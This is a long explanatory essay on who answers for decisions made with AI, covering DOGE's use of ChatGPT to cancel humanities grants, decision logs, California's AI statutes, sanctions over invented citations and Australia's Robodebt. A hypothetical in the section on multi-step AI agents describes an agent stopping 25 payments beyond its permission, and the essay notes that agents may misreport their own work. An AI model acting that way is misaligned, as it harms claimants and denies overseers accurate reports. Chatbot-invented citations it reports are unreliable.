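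Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into the spreadsheets that he and Cavanaugh used to choose which grants to cut. Neither man read the grant applications. They sent their lists to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, the official Congress had put in charge of its grants. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the explanations. He asked Fox to spare projects that clearly had no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

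The notices still went out under McDonald's name. DOGE staff wrote them, typed "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the agency. One version said that grantees had failed to comply with the terms of their grants and that NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. It mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, and DOGE had not checked whether any grantee had broken the terms.

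McMahon called McDonald's signature a "fig leaf". McDonald testified that he had made the final decisions, but he could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not. A signature is still persuasive. The Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, an encyclopedia entry published after the ruling, states that McDonald cancelled the grants based on information from subordinates, even though McMahon had found him powerless to stop DOGE.

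### Blaming ChatGPT

The government argued that any discrimination in the answers was attributable to ChatGPT, because Fox had used it only to bring out context in the descriptions. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, decided what would count against a grant, and then adopted the answers as its own. She saw no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had seriously reviewed them, and the government could not name one grant that Fox had saved because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

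Fox had also defended some of the answers under oath. He agreed that a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust related to DEI because it focused on Jewish culture and women's voices. McMahon held that when the government adopts an AI's classifications in its official actions, those classifications become the government's own for constitutional purposes. She observed that lawyers who file briefs with citations invented by an AI could offer the same excuse, but that most accept their punishment.

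Ascher's main lesson in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026) is that language models are tools. He thinks agencies should use them only as far as accountable officials can review and validate the models' work.

If Fox had rejected fifty of ChatGPT's answers and recorded why, the government's lawyers could have shown that a person was exercising judgement. They would probably still have lost, because applying the same criterion carefully would still have been discrimination, and neither man had the power to cancel a grant.

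The spreadsheets preserved the question, ChatGPT's answers and the reasons that DOGE adopted. The court relied heavily on depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before any trial, for most of what the other fields in Maya's entry cover, such as what Fox and Cavanaugh had read and who had typed the signature. ACLS lists the exhibits on its website, including a spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers, and provides videos of depositions.

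McMahon also suspected that ChatGPT gave reasons for calling grants DEI because Fox's repeated requests suggested that he wanted them. She was guessing, and ChatGPT did answer no in some cases. Someone who knew the exact version of ChatGPT and still had access to it could test her theory by wording the question more neutrally and running the grant descriptions again. This is a good reason to record the version in the log.

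Ascher points out that such direct evidence of a discriminatory motive is extremely rare in constitutional litigation, and officials may learn from the case to avoid leaving it. An official might ask a blander question, or ask a chatbot on his own phone. If the agency's software saves every prompt automatically, he can't edit the question afterwards, but the software can't record what he types on his phone. The agency could refuse to act on any AI-assisted decision that has no log entry, though this would help only if somebody checked.

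The ruling required the government to withdraw the notices but not to pay the grantees immediately. According to the Free Speech Center, NEH had begun restoring grants by 30 June. On 24 July, Veltman (2026) reported for NPR in *NEH announces $41M in new grants* that it was still unclear when the money would arrive. Fox and Cavanaugh were defendants only in their official capacities, and McMahon awarded no damages. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, ACLS had filed its own appeal in August 2025 after an earlier order dismissed part of its case. The 2026 ruling comes from a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow it.

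### Records that appeared late or never

Little of this evidence was available when the lawsuits began. In a July 2025 order, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) described the notices only as "purportedly signed" by McDonald. McMahon, who also wrote that order, thought at the time that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to prove DOGE had exceeded its authority.

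The government then gave the court 27 documents as the complete record. In December, McMahon found that they contained no explanation written at the time of how the grants were selected, who had applied the criteria or what information they had reviewed. She ordered the government to supply what was missing, and it produced about 3,700 more documents, including the first evidence about ChatGPT. In May 2026, with those documents and the depositions available, she ruled for the plaintiffs on the question of DOGE's authority.

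A man who has lost a disability payment is unlikely to have a team of lawyers, and a tribunal probably won't order the agency to produce thousands of documents for a single claim. So he depends on what the agency wrote down when it made the decision.

Some of the evidence in the NEH case was missing because McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had used the messaging app Signal, which had automatically deleted messages. Fox and Cavanaugh testified that they had used it mainly for logistics and brief updates. ACLS and its fellow plaintiffs asked for sanctions. McMahon criticised the government's record-keeping but refused to impose them, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the lawsuit.

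Her decision follows from the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, but that rule gives officials little reason to be careful. If the remaining evidence is strong, the other side wins anyway, and the court will see no harm in the deletion. Otherwise, the other side will struggle to show what the lost messages contained.

Software can also discard records by design. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025) reported in *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency* that a program that drafts police reports from body-camera audio did not keep its original drafts. If a finished report contained an error, nobody could check the draft to see whether the officer or the software had introduced it.

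California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police to disclose when they use AI to write a report and to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report. They must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any footage it drew on. A defence lawyer can then see what the officer changed. If the officer changed nothing, the lawyer still won't know how much of the draft he checked, so a decision log needs more than the first draft.

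### Logging under the EU's AI Act

The logs that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems mostly record system events. Article 12 requires developers to build these systems so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Article 19 requires the developer to keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise, and Article 26(6) places the same duty on the organisation that uses the system. None of this applies to benefits systems before December 2027.

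Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Logs for these systems must record when each use began and ended, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A court could find out who verified a match, but not what convinced them. For a benefits system, the three articles do not require a record of what the officer read or why she agreed with the mark.

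The words "under its control" could also cause trouble if the benefits system runs on the software company's servers, because the agency may not hold the logs. It would then need a contract that gives it copies, preferably signed before any claimant appeals.

Six months may be too short a time to keep log entries. DOGE cancelled the grants in April 2025, and the evidence about ChatGPT reached the court only after the order in December. Under a six-month limit, the records could have disappeared in October, unless the lawsuits filed in May had led someone to preserve them. A benefits agency should keep an entry at least until the claimant can no longer appeal. Keeping entries longer increases the privacy risk, because the log describes people's illnesses and finances, and a thief could steal five years of entries instead of six months. Maya's entry reduces this risk by citing "doctor's letter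 of 12 May" without copying the diagnosis.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) starts from what a reviewer would need to know. It borrows from administrative law, under which courts examine both an official's decision and how she reached it. It treats automated decision-making as a process that begins when an organisation commissions a system and continues through building the model, using it and investigating its decisions. People make choices at each stage, so each stage needs suitable records.

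Joan's case shows why records of the earlier stages matter. Her entry would show that she had no access to the medical files, but not who removed it. To find that out, the tribunal would need the records from when the agency bought the system and designed her screen. If the manager had written "remove file access to save three minutes per claim", the tribunal would know whom to question.

### When an AI agent takes many steps

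An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files and sending messages, without asking a person before each one. Suppose the claims manager tells an agent, "Clear the duplicate claims by Friday." The agent searches thousands of files and finds 212 duplicates, which the manager approves for closure. It also writes to 40 other claimants asking for proof of identity. When 25 of them don't reply within two days, it stops their payments.

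Nobody chose the two-day deadline. If the log contained only the manager's instruction, the 25 stopped payments would look like his decision. A reviewer might never find those payments in a log of every search, because it would have thousands of trivial entries. An agent's log has to include the authority a person gave the agent.

| What to record | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| The instruction and who gave it | Claims manager, 5 October, 9:12: "Clear the duplicate claims by Friday" |
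| What the agent may do | Read claim files, write to claimants, close exact duplicates after approval. May not stop any other payment |
| The manager's own authority | Agency rules allow claims managers to close duplicates |
| When the permission ends and who can withdraw it | Friday, 17:00. The manager or the duty supervisor |
| Approvals | Manager approved 212 closures with one click at 15:40, after 90 seconds on the list |
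| Work passed to other agents | Address checks, with permission to read files only |

This record shows investigators that the agent had no permission to stop the 25 payments. They would then ask why the payment system accepted the agent's commands and who had set it up that way. If the manager had given the agent permission to "resolve suspicious claims", the stops would have been within its authority, and he would have to explain why he gave such broad permission to software that could cut off people's income.

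The log should record the manager's authority because he can't pass on a power he doesn't have. If Fox had told an agent to cancel the humanities grants, a perfect record of the instruction would have traced the cancellations to a man who had no right to order them. When one agent hands work to another, the log should also record what permission went with it, so that a reviewer can follow the chain back to a person.

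Each action an AI agent takes that affects someone outside the agency, such as sending a letter or stopping a payment, needs its own entry with the evidence behind it and the permission it relied on. The agent's searches can stay in the system log, where an investigator can find them if necessary. The entries should come from the payment and email systems that carried out the actions, because an agent's summary of its own work may leave out a step or describe one that never happened.

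Approvals need the same detail, because a single click can cover hundreds of people. The manager spent 90 seconds on the list of 212 claims, an average of less than half a second each, and nobody could tell that from an entry that read only "approved".

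## Rules that settle whose decision it was

A log can show that the claims manager approved 212 closures in 90 seconds, but it can't show whether those closures legally count as his decisions. That depends on an attribution rule, which sets out in advance whose decision each closure is.

Some attribution rules forbid people from blaming the machine, and others hold whoever signs a document responsible for everything in it. A legislature can also reserve a decision for a person, or require a person to corroborate the system's output before anyone acts on it. These rules bind different people, and each works badly in some cases.

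### Rules against blaming the machine

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because he had not asked for it before flying. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and civil lawsuits, recounts that Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02 in damages and fees.

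California has since written the tribunal's answer into section 1714.46 of its Civil Code. The law, in force since January 2026, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars such a defendant from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Its definition of AI is broad enough to include a system that marks benefit claims.

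Supporters argued that injured people would otherwise have nobody to sue. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from one of the bill's sponsors, points out that AI has no bank account and no liability insurance. It compares a company that blames its AI to a negligent owner who blames their dangerous dog. The institute also wanted to settle the question before companies spent years litigating it.

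Two technology industry groups, Chamber of Progress and TechNet, opposed the bill. Chamber of Progress objected that the bill barred a defence before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue. TechNet feared that it would create strict liability, under which a company must pay for harm even if it did nothing wrong. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in its own analysis, also called *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), that the bill left the grounds for liability unchanged and only removed a defence that nobody appeared to have used in California. That answers TechNet's concern, but it also suggests that the law will change the result of few lawsuits.

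TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also warned the Senate committee that courts might read the bill as excluding evidence about what caused the harm, whether the defendant could have foreseen it, and whether someone else was at fault. The final law expressly allows all three kinds of evidence. According to the Children's Advocacy Institute, amendments in the Senate ended the opposition.

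The amended law does much less about unforeseeable errors than its early supporters hoped. In May 2025, the Assembly committee expected the bill to matter most when an AI tool did something its owner did not want and nobody had designed. It quoted a colleague's analysis that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that their AI had acted unforeseeably. The final text still allows defendants to argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

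In the example of the benefits system that misreads a hospital's reports after a layout change, everyone took reasonable care. The agency is not allowed to argue in court that the system stopped the payments by itself, but it can argue that no careful agency could have foreseen the error. If the court agrees, a claimant who sues for negligence will lose, so the law leaves the most likely kind of responsibility gap open.

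The software company could also use the evidence about other people's fault against Ruth, by arguing that she should have read the file. California nearly barred this argument in health care. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a bill, AB 2575, would have stopped anyone who developed, modified or used an AI tool from arguing that a health worker's failure to override it was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. David Simon of the California Hospital Association told Capitol Weekly that his group read the bill as shielding clinicians whose overrides hurt patients. The bill's author, Assemblymember Ortega, replied that clinicians would still have to meet the usual standard of care.

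Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 in September 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), he considered the bill's standard of evidence impractical and thought the labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The second objection doesn't concern superseding causes, because the commissioner's role was to hear workers' retaliation complaints. A later bill could keep the ban and drop the commissioner. Until then, a company that sells diagnostic software in California can still blame the doctor who trusted the software, though not the software itself.

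### Rules that make the signatory answer

Lawyers must follow a stricter rule. In US federal civil cases, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law behind it. Judges now apply this duty when a filing cites court cases that a chatbot invented.

In *Withers v. Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in Mississippi, both sides cited invented cases. According to *Judicial Notice (06.14.26)* (Lat, 2026), two out-of-state lawyers prepared the filings without verifying their sources, and two local lawyers signed them without reading them. Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four from the case. She fined the out-of-state lawyers $2,500 and $3,500 and barred them from her district for two years, and she fined the local lawyers $1,000 each.

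Nobody accused the two local lawyers of using AI. Like Ruth, they had the document in front of them and could refuse to sign it. Aycock called the case "a prime example of the risk associated with serving as a rubberstamp", according to Blaze News' *Livid judge cancels trial and busts lawyers for faking briefs with AI* (2026).

A court can also apply the rule without finding out where an invented case came from. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a barrister cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim and denied using AI to find them. The High Court in England reasoned that she had either used AI or deliberately included false citations, and that either was serious enough for contempt of court. The judges did not start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior, but they referred her to her regulator.

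The same judgment covered a solicitor whose client had done the legal research with AI tools. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. The solicitor had trusted his client to get the law right, though clients normally rely on their solicitors for that. The court referred him to his regulator as well.

The rule works well for citations because a lawyer can check them. Checking that a case exists takes a few minutes, and checking that it contains the quoted words takes a little longer. Checking the quotations matters too. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, reports on a criminal case, *United States v. Johnson-Ferris*, in which a lawyer's AI tool cited real cases but made up quotations from them. The appeals court reprimanded the lawyer, vacated the result and gave the defendant a new lawyer.

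The rule works poorly when a lawyer lets a chatbot choose her client's whole argument and then checks every citation. Each case exists and each quotation is accurate, so no judge will notice a problem. If the chatbot overlooked a better argument, the client may lose a case he should have won. The lawyer is also formally responsible for that choice, but her client would have to show that a competent lawyer would have argued differently, which is much harder than showing that a cited case does not exist.

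The rule also doesn't make anyone else share the consequences with the lawyer. One lawyer sued OpenAI and the court officials who referred her for discipline over an AI-assisted brief. Mealey's *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney's AI-Disciplinary Referral* (2026) reports that judicial immunity protected the officials. The judge declined to hear the product liability claims against OpenAI because they arose under state law, so the court did not decide whether a developer owes anything to a lawyer who failed to check the AI's output.

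### Whether sanctions have reduced false citations

Sanctions have not stopped lawyers from citing invented cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that relied on several, and newspapers around the world covered it. Almost three years later, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 for using AI to write "a substantial portion, if not all" of a brief without verifying it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026). In an opinion filed the same day, the Fifth Circuit (2026) recalled that one of its own judges had been listed in the New York brief as a panel member in an imaginary case.

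It is harder to say whether sanctions have made false citations rarer than they would otherwise be. Saxena reports that the law professor Harry Surden, speaking at a conference in April 2026, put the number of recorded incidents in US federal courts at 1,000 or more. The count could be large or growing even if sanctions work, because lawyers use AI far more than they did in 2023, and judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for.

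Suppose lawyers file 10,000 briefs drafted with AI in one year, 2 percent contain an invented case, and courts catch a quarter of those. That makes 50 recorded incidents. Two years later, lawyers file 60,000 such briefs, 1 percent contain an invented case, and courts catch half of those. Recorded incidents have risen sixfold, to 300, although the share of briefs with an invented case has halved. The number of bad briefs has still tripled, from 200 to 600, so judges would be right to feel that the problem had got worse.

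No official body collects the figures that would show whether sanctions reduce invented citations. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a letter to Senator Grassley from the office that administers the federal courts, which knew of incidents "anecdotally" but did not track them nationally. The courts could take a random sample of filings every few months, check each citation with software, and publish the share of filings with an invented case. They would also have to compare courts that sanction heavily with courts that don't, because newer AI systems may invent fewer cases, which would lower the rate everywhere, whatever judges did.

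The fines may be too small to make lawyers check their briefs. Suppose checking a brief takes an hour that is worth $300 to a lawyer working for a fixed fee. If one unchecked brief in ten contains an invented case and courts catch half of those, a fine of $2,500 costs her an average of $125 for each brief she doesn't check, less than the hour is worth. If she is also banned from a district for two years and loses $50,000 in work, the average rises by $2,500, more than eight times the value of the hour, and publicity may cost her more still.

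Deterrence also assumes that a lawyer knows the risk and thinks about it. The lawyers in *Withers* had run out of time. In *Ayinde*, the judges thought guidance for individual lawyers had not been enough, and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps. A firm could run each brief through citation-checking software before anyone signs it, which would protect clients even from lawyers who don't know the risk.

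### Rules that reserve a decision for a person

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The rule binds the organisation that controls the data, not the employee who uses the system.

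The right has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision when this is necessary for a contract with the person, when the person explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards for the person's interests. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result. A parliament could use the third to let a benefits agency stop payments automatically.

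Companies could try to use the word "solely" to avoid the rule. If one company supplies a credit score and a bank's employee turns down the loan, both can deny having made an automated decision, the company because it only calculated a number and the bank because a person decided. The EU's Court of Justice considered this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the company described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

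The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the applicant might get an explanation from neither company, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA could explain it but would have no duty to. The judgment therefore attributes the decision to whoever in effect made it, even when someone else formally issued it.

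This fits the benefits office fairly well. If the software company runs the system and Joan's agency nearly always follows the mark, a court might find that the mark was the decision. But the test depends on what the recipient does with the score, and the company that produces it may not know. One bank might turn down 98 of every 100 applicants with a certain score, while another interviews them all and turns down 60. The same score is probably an automated decision for the first bank's applicants but may not be for the second's. The company would have to investigate how its customers use its scores before it could know which law applies to it.

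California's AB 1979, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect in January 2027, covers AI systems whose output informs decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment", according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). They may not let AI independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person, or let it direct unlicensed staff in performing one. State licensing boards can enforce these duties.

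Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. The April version would have barred clinical decisions based solely on the output of such a system and required a professional to exercise independent judgement when approving a decision, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). By July, the bill required only that a facility take reasonable steps to preserve the professional's ability to exercise that judgement, according to a later analysis by the board. Holland & Knight's summary of the final law describes a provider who "exercises" her judgement, which is more than the law requires.

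The difference matters for a radiologist who behaves like Ruth. Suppose the hospital gives her the full scan, ten minutes and complete freedom to disagree, and she approves the AI's reading without looking at the scan. The April version would have covered this. Under the final version, the hospital has probably done its duty, because she had the ability to review the scan herself, even though she chose not to use it. The patient can still sue for malpractice, but AB 1979 adds little to his case.

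AB 1979 could do more for a radiologist in Joan's position. A hospital that allows her 20 seconds for each scan, or shows her the AI's conclusion without the image, leaves her barely able to judge for herself. The law doesn't set a minimum time or require that she see the image, so the licensing boards and courts will have to decide what steps are reasonable. If they ask how long a competent doctor needs and whether she had that long, the law would protect patients better than its mild wording suggests.

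### Rules that require corroboration

On the same day, Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which applies to public and private employers in California from July 2027. It covers systems that issue a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human discretion. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) sets two tests for decisions to discipline or dismiss an employee.

An employer may not rely "solely" on such a system. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the output or other relevant evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

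An employer that relied primarily on the system must also give the employee a separate written notice with the decision. The notice must disclose that reliance, confirm that a person reviewed and corroborated the output, and name someone the employee can contact. It must also state that the employee may request a description of their own data and that the employer may not retaliate if they use their rights.

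This goes further than Article 22, because an employer can't escape the law just by having a manager approve the output. The manager has to find support for it. Ruth's habit of reading the mark and pressing "stop" would not be enough. If she signed a notice claiming she had corroborated the output, she would be making a false statement to the person she had dismissed.

The main weakness is that the corroborating evidence can be the same data that caused the system's error. Suppose an attendance system merges the records of two warehouse workers with the same name and reports that one of them has missed 14 shifts. His manager counts 14 missed shifts in the attendance records and confirms the dismissal. She has complied with the law but is as wrong as Maya was. The worker could request a description of his data, notice shifts that weren't his and complain, but the law gives him no express right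 to make the employer reconsider.

The law does not define "primarily," so the National Law Review expects litigation over the word. A manager might dismiss a worker because of a productivity score of 31 out of 100 and two written complaints from supervisors. She would not have dismissed him for the score alone or the complaints alone. If "primarily" means that the score was necessary to the decision, she relied primarily on the score, but also primarily on the complaints. If it means that the score counted for more than everything else combined, someone has to work out how she weighed the score against the complaints, and she may not know herself.

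A court could look at her decisions as a group instead. If she dismissed 48 of the 50 workers the system rated lowest, and nobody else, she probably relied mostly on the score. But the 48 might have been the worst workers, and she might have found this out for herself. A decision log that recorded her view before she saw the score would help a court tell which had happened, but SB 947 does not require one.

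The employer first decides for itself whether it relied primarily on the system, and it has a motive to say no, because admitting reliance means it has to corroborate the decision and send the notice. If it denies reliance, it sends nothing, and the employee may never learn that a system rated him. The law includes a rule for enforcement proceedings that is meant to correct for this. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system for the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied. But an employee who received no notice may struggle to show even that a system was involved.

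He also can't sue under SB 947 alone. The state's labor commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Prosecutors can also seek other remedies, including punitive damages and court orders. The National Law Review says employees may try to use another California statute, which lets workers seek civil penalties for labor code violations. According to the version summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), earlier drafts let workers sue for damages and get a copy of their last 12 months of data. Legislators removed the right to sue and replaced the copy with a description.

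Corroborating a dismissal properly costs $120 if it takes two hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour. An employer that cares only about the $500 penalty won't do it unless the state catches at least 24 percent of violations. That is a high rate for an office that also has to police unpaid wages across California.

The law covers less than its nickname suggests. According to the National Law Review, a broader bill of the same name, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have covered hiring, promotion, job assignments and independent contractors. The new law covers none of these. It also does not define "termination", so a court may have to decide whether it applies to layoffs, the main subject of the 2026 survey of managers who use AI. Unions can waive the law in a collective agreement that meets certain conditions, including protection from algorithmic management.

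### The benefits officers under each rule

Several of these rules would not cover a benefits office, and some bind the agency rather than its staff. The table shows how each rule would treat a wrongly stopped payment if it applied.

| Rule | Ruth left the file closed | Maya was misled by a merged file | Joan could not open the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blaming the machine (AB 316) | Neither she nor the agency can say the system did it | The same, but she can show that she could not have foreseen the error | The same, but she can point to the manager who removed her access |
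| The signatory answers | She answers, and deserves to | She made a reasonable inquiry, so she should escape a penalty | She answers for something she had no means of checking |
| No solely automated decisions (Article 22) | May apply if she approves marks by routine | Probably does not apply | Probably applies |
| The person keeps the ability to judge (AB 1979) | Satisfied | Satisfied | The agency breaks the rule |
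| Someone must corroborate the output (SB 947) | The agency breaks the rule | Satisfied, because the false record supports the mark | The agency breaks the rule |

Maya's claimant does badly under all of these rules. He might have kept his money if the agency had required corroboration from a source the system had not used, such as a phone call to ask him about his job. If a call takes ten minutes, calling all 60 claimants would take 600 minutes, which is longer than the 480-minute working day. The agency could instead reserve calls for cases that depend on a single record. With six of those a day, each officer would spend an hour on calls.

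The signature rule is harshest on Joan, who would probably lose her job if she refused to sign. A lawyer can refuse to sign a brief she has not read, and her profession expects her to. An agency that wanted to adopt the lawyers' rule would first have to give its officers the lawyers' powers, including the power to leave a letter unsigned until they had seen the evidence.

### When the decision is yours and nothing happens

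Deciding whose act something was does not guarantee that the person will face consequences. In the case over the cancelled humanities grants, the court treated ChatGPT's answers as the government's own, but the two officials who had relied on them paid no damages. Judges have even stronger protection.

After losing a ruling in a Nevada state court, T. Matthew Phillips sued the judge, Mari Parlade, alleging that she had let AI make the entire decision. Berman (2026) reports in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even If a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI* that a federal court dismissed the lawsuit on 12 August 2026 because judges have absolute immunity from such claims.

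Immunity covers judicial acts, so Phillips argued that a ruling made without human judgement was not a judicial act. He also argued that Parlade acted outside her jurisdiction by delegating the whole decision. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* explains that the federal judge, Gloria Navarro, rejected both arguments because producing a decision in a pending case is a normal part of a judge's work and Phillips had no legal support for the jurisdiction claim. Navarro did not find that Parlade had used AI, or that judges may delegate their decisions to it.

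The lawyers in *Withers* had to pay because the filings were theirs, while Parlade could not be sued because the ruling counted as her judicial act. Phillips needed the court to accept that a machine had decided his case, but the court treated the ruling as a judge's work whether or not a machine had written it.

Immunity has a legitimate purpose. If every losing party could sue the judge, judges might start ruling for whoever seemed most likely to sue. Phillips could still appeal or file a disciplinary complaint, but an appeal examines whether the ruling was right. If a chatbot produced a sound ruling, he would have no remedy for the fact that nobody had considered his case.

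Judges have nonetheless begun to face consequences when AI errors appear in their rulings. In March 2026, a California appeals court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the citations the parties had submitted, Saxena reports. In October, the Fifth Circuit vacated a federal judge's injunction in a case about a Mississippi education law and reassigned the case. The judge's law clerk had used AI to draft an order that cited a nonexistent decision, misidentified the parties and quoted invented passages of the law. The judge had called the errors "clerical", according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

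Overley (2026), in *'Grave Errors'*, reports that the appeals court called the judge's use of AI careless. But the court's opinion also suggested that it was "perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" that had ignored the law. Even as a jibe, this treats blaming the AI as the kinder explanation, an excuse that courts refuse to accept from lawyers. The judge lost the case and some of his reputation, but he kept his post and paid nothing.

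A New York legislator wants heavier penalties for judges who recklessly cite cases invented by AI. Under a November 2026 bill, they could face sanctions or referral for possible impeachment (Berg, 2026, *NY Bill Takes Aim At Judges' Use Of Fake AI Legal Authority*). The bill targets the error that is easiest to prove. It would not apply to a judge who asked a chatbot who should win and copied the answer after confirming that every case in it was real.

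## Dividing responsibility between individual, employer and developer

Several people usually contribute to a payment being wrongly stopped. An inquiry can go wrong by blaming the person closest to the claimant, who may have had little control, or by blaming nobody because everyone followed a procedure.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents involving automated systems and the news coverage of them, and found that responsibility could be misplaced on a person who had only limited control over what the system did. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of Elish's cases is the Air France plane that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, after ice blocked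 its speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots made fatal errors, but they had little practice at flying by hand at that height because the autopilot normally flew the plane.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson introduced the phrase "many hands", which Bovens used for the opposite difficulty, in a 1980 article about public officials. Like Bovens, Thompson preferred to hold each official accountable for their own contribution, unless ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

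Dan Davies argues in his 2024 book *The Unaccountability Machine* that organisations often adopt procedures that leave nobody accountable for a decision, sometimes deliberately. He calls this an accountability sink. An airline passenger who loses his seat on an overbooked flight can complain to the gate agent, but she can't change the policy, and the people who wrote it will never hear him.

Joan's case fits both descriptions. Suppose a newspaper reports that the agency cut off a seriously ill man, and the agency responds that a trained officer reviewed his claim, names Joan and disciplines her. She has then become a moral crumple zone, because she takes the blame for a decision she made with only two buttons to choose from and no medical evidence.

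Suppose the claimant phones the agency instead. Joan tells him she followed the mark. Her manager says the agency bought the system through the proper process. The software company says that its customer sets the threshold and that a human makes every decision. All of this is true, but the claimant has reached an accountability sink, where no one answers for the decision.

The facts are the same in both versions, but the first holds the person who signed the letter responsible and the second holds no one responsible. Nobody in either version asks who took away the officers' access to the files, so next month's claimants will have the same problem. An agency can even use both versions, telling the public that Joan is responsible and telling Joan, when she objects to her screen, that she is only following the process.

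### How Robodebt calculated debts

Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian government scheme known as Robodebt demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received social security benefits. It used simple automation, without machine learning or anything else most people would now call AI, and its central calculation was a division that anyone could do on paper. It is relevant here because it is one of the best-documented cases of an organisation harming people through an automated process, and because several official bodies have since tried to work out which individuals should be held responsible.

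To recover overpayments, the Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their tax records. The department, now called Services Australia, says it calculated some debts from averaged tax-office income when nobody explained a difference. Averaging spreads a person's income evenly over a period, but benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight.

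In a made-up example, a student earns A$1,200 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then stops work and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her income for the year is A$15,600, which averages A$600 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, a calculation based on that average would give an overpayment of A$250 a fortnight, or A$3,250 in all, even though she owes nothing.

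Averaging is accurate for someone with a steady wage. But many people on benefits work irregularly, and the tax year doesn't match the academic year, as an expert for the later public inquiry explained in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation).

The department had used tax data to look for mismatches before, and people, rather than an algorithm, devised the averaging method. BTW Media argues that the changes were the scale, the online process and who had to find the evidence. People had to enter their old pay details or get records from employers, and if they didn't, the system could use the average instead. The scheme covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator. Someone who received a letter in 2016 might therefore have needed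 payslips from a café that had closed four years earlier.

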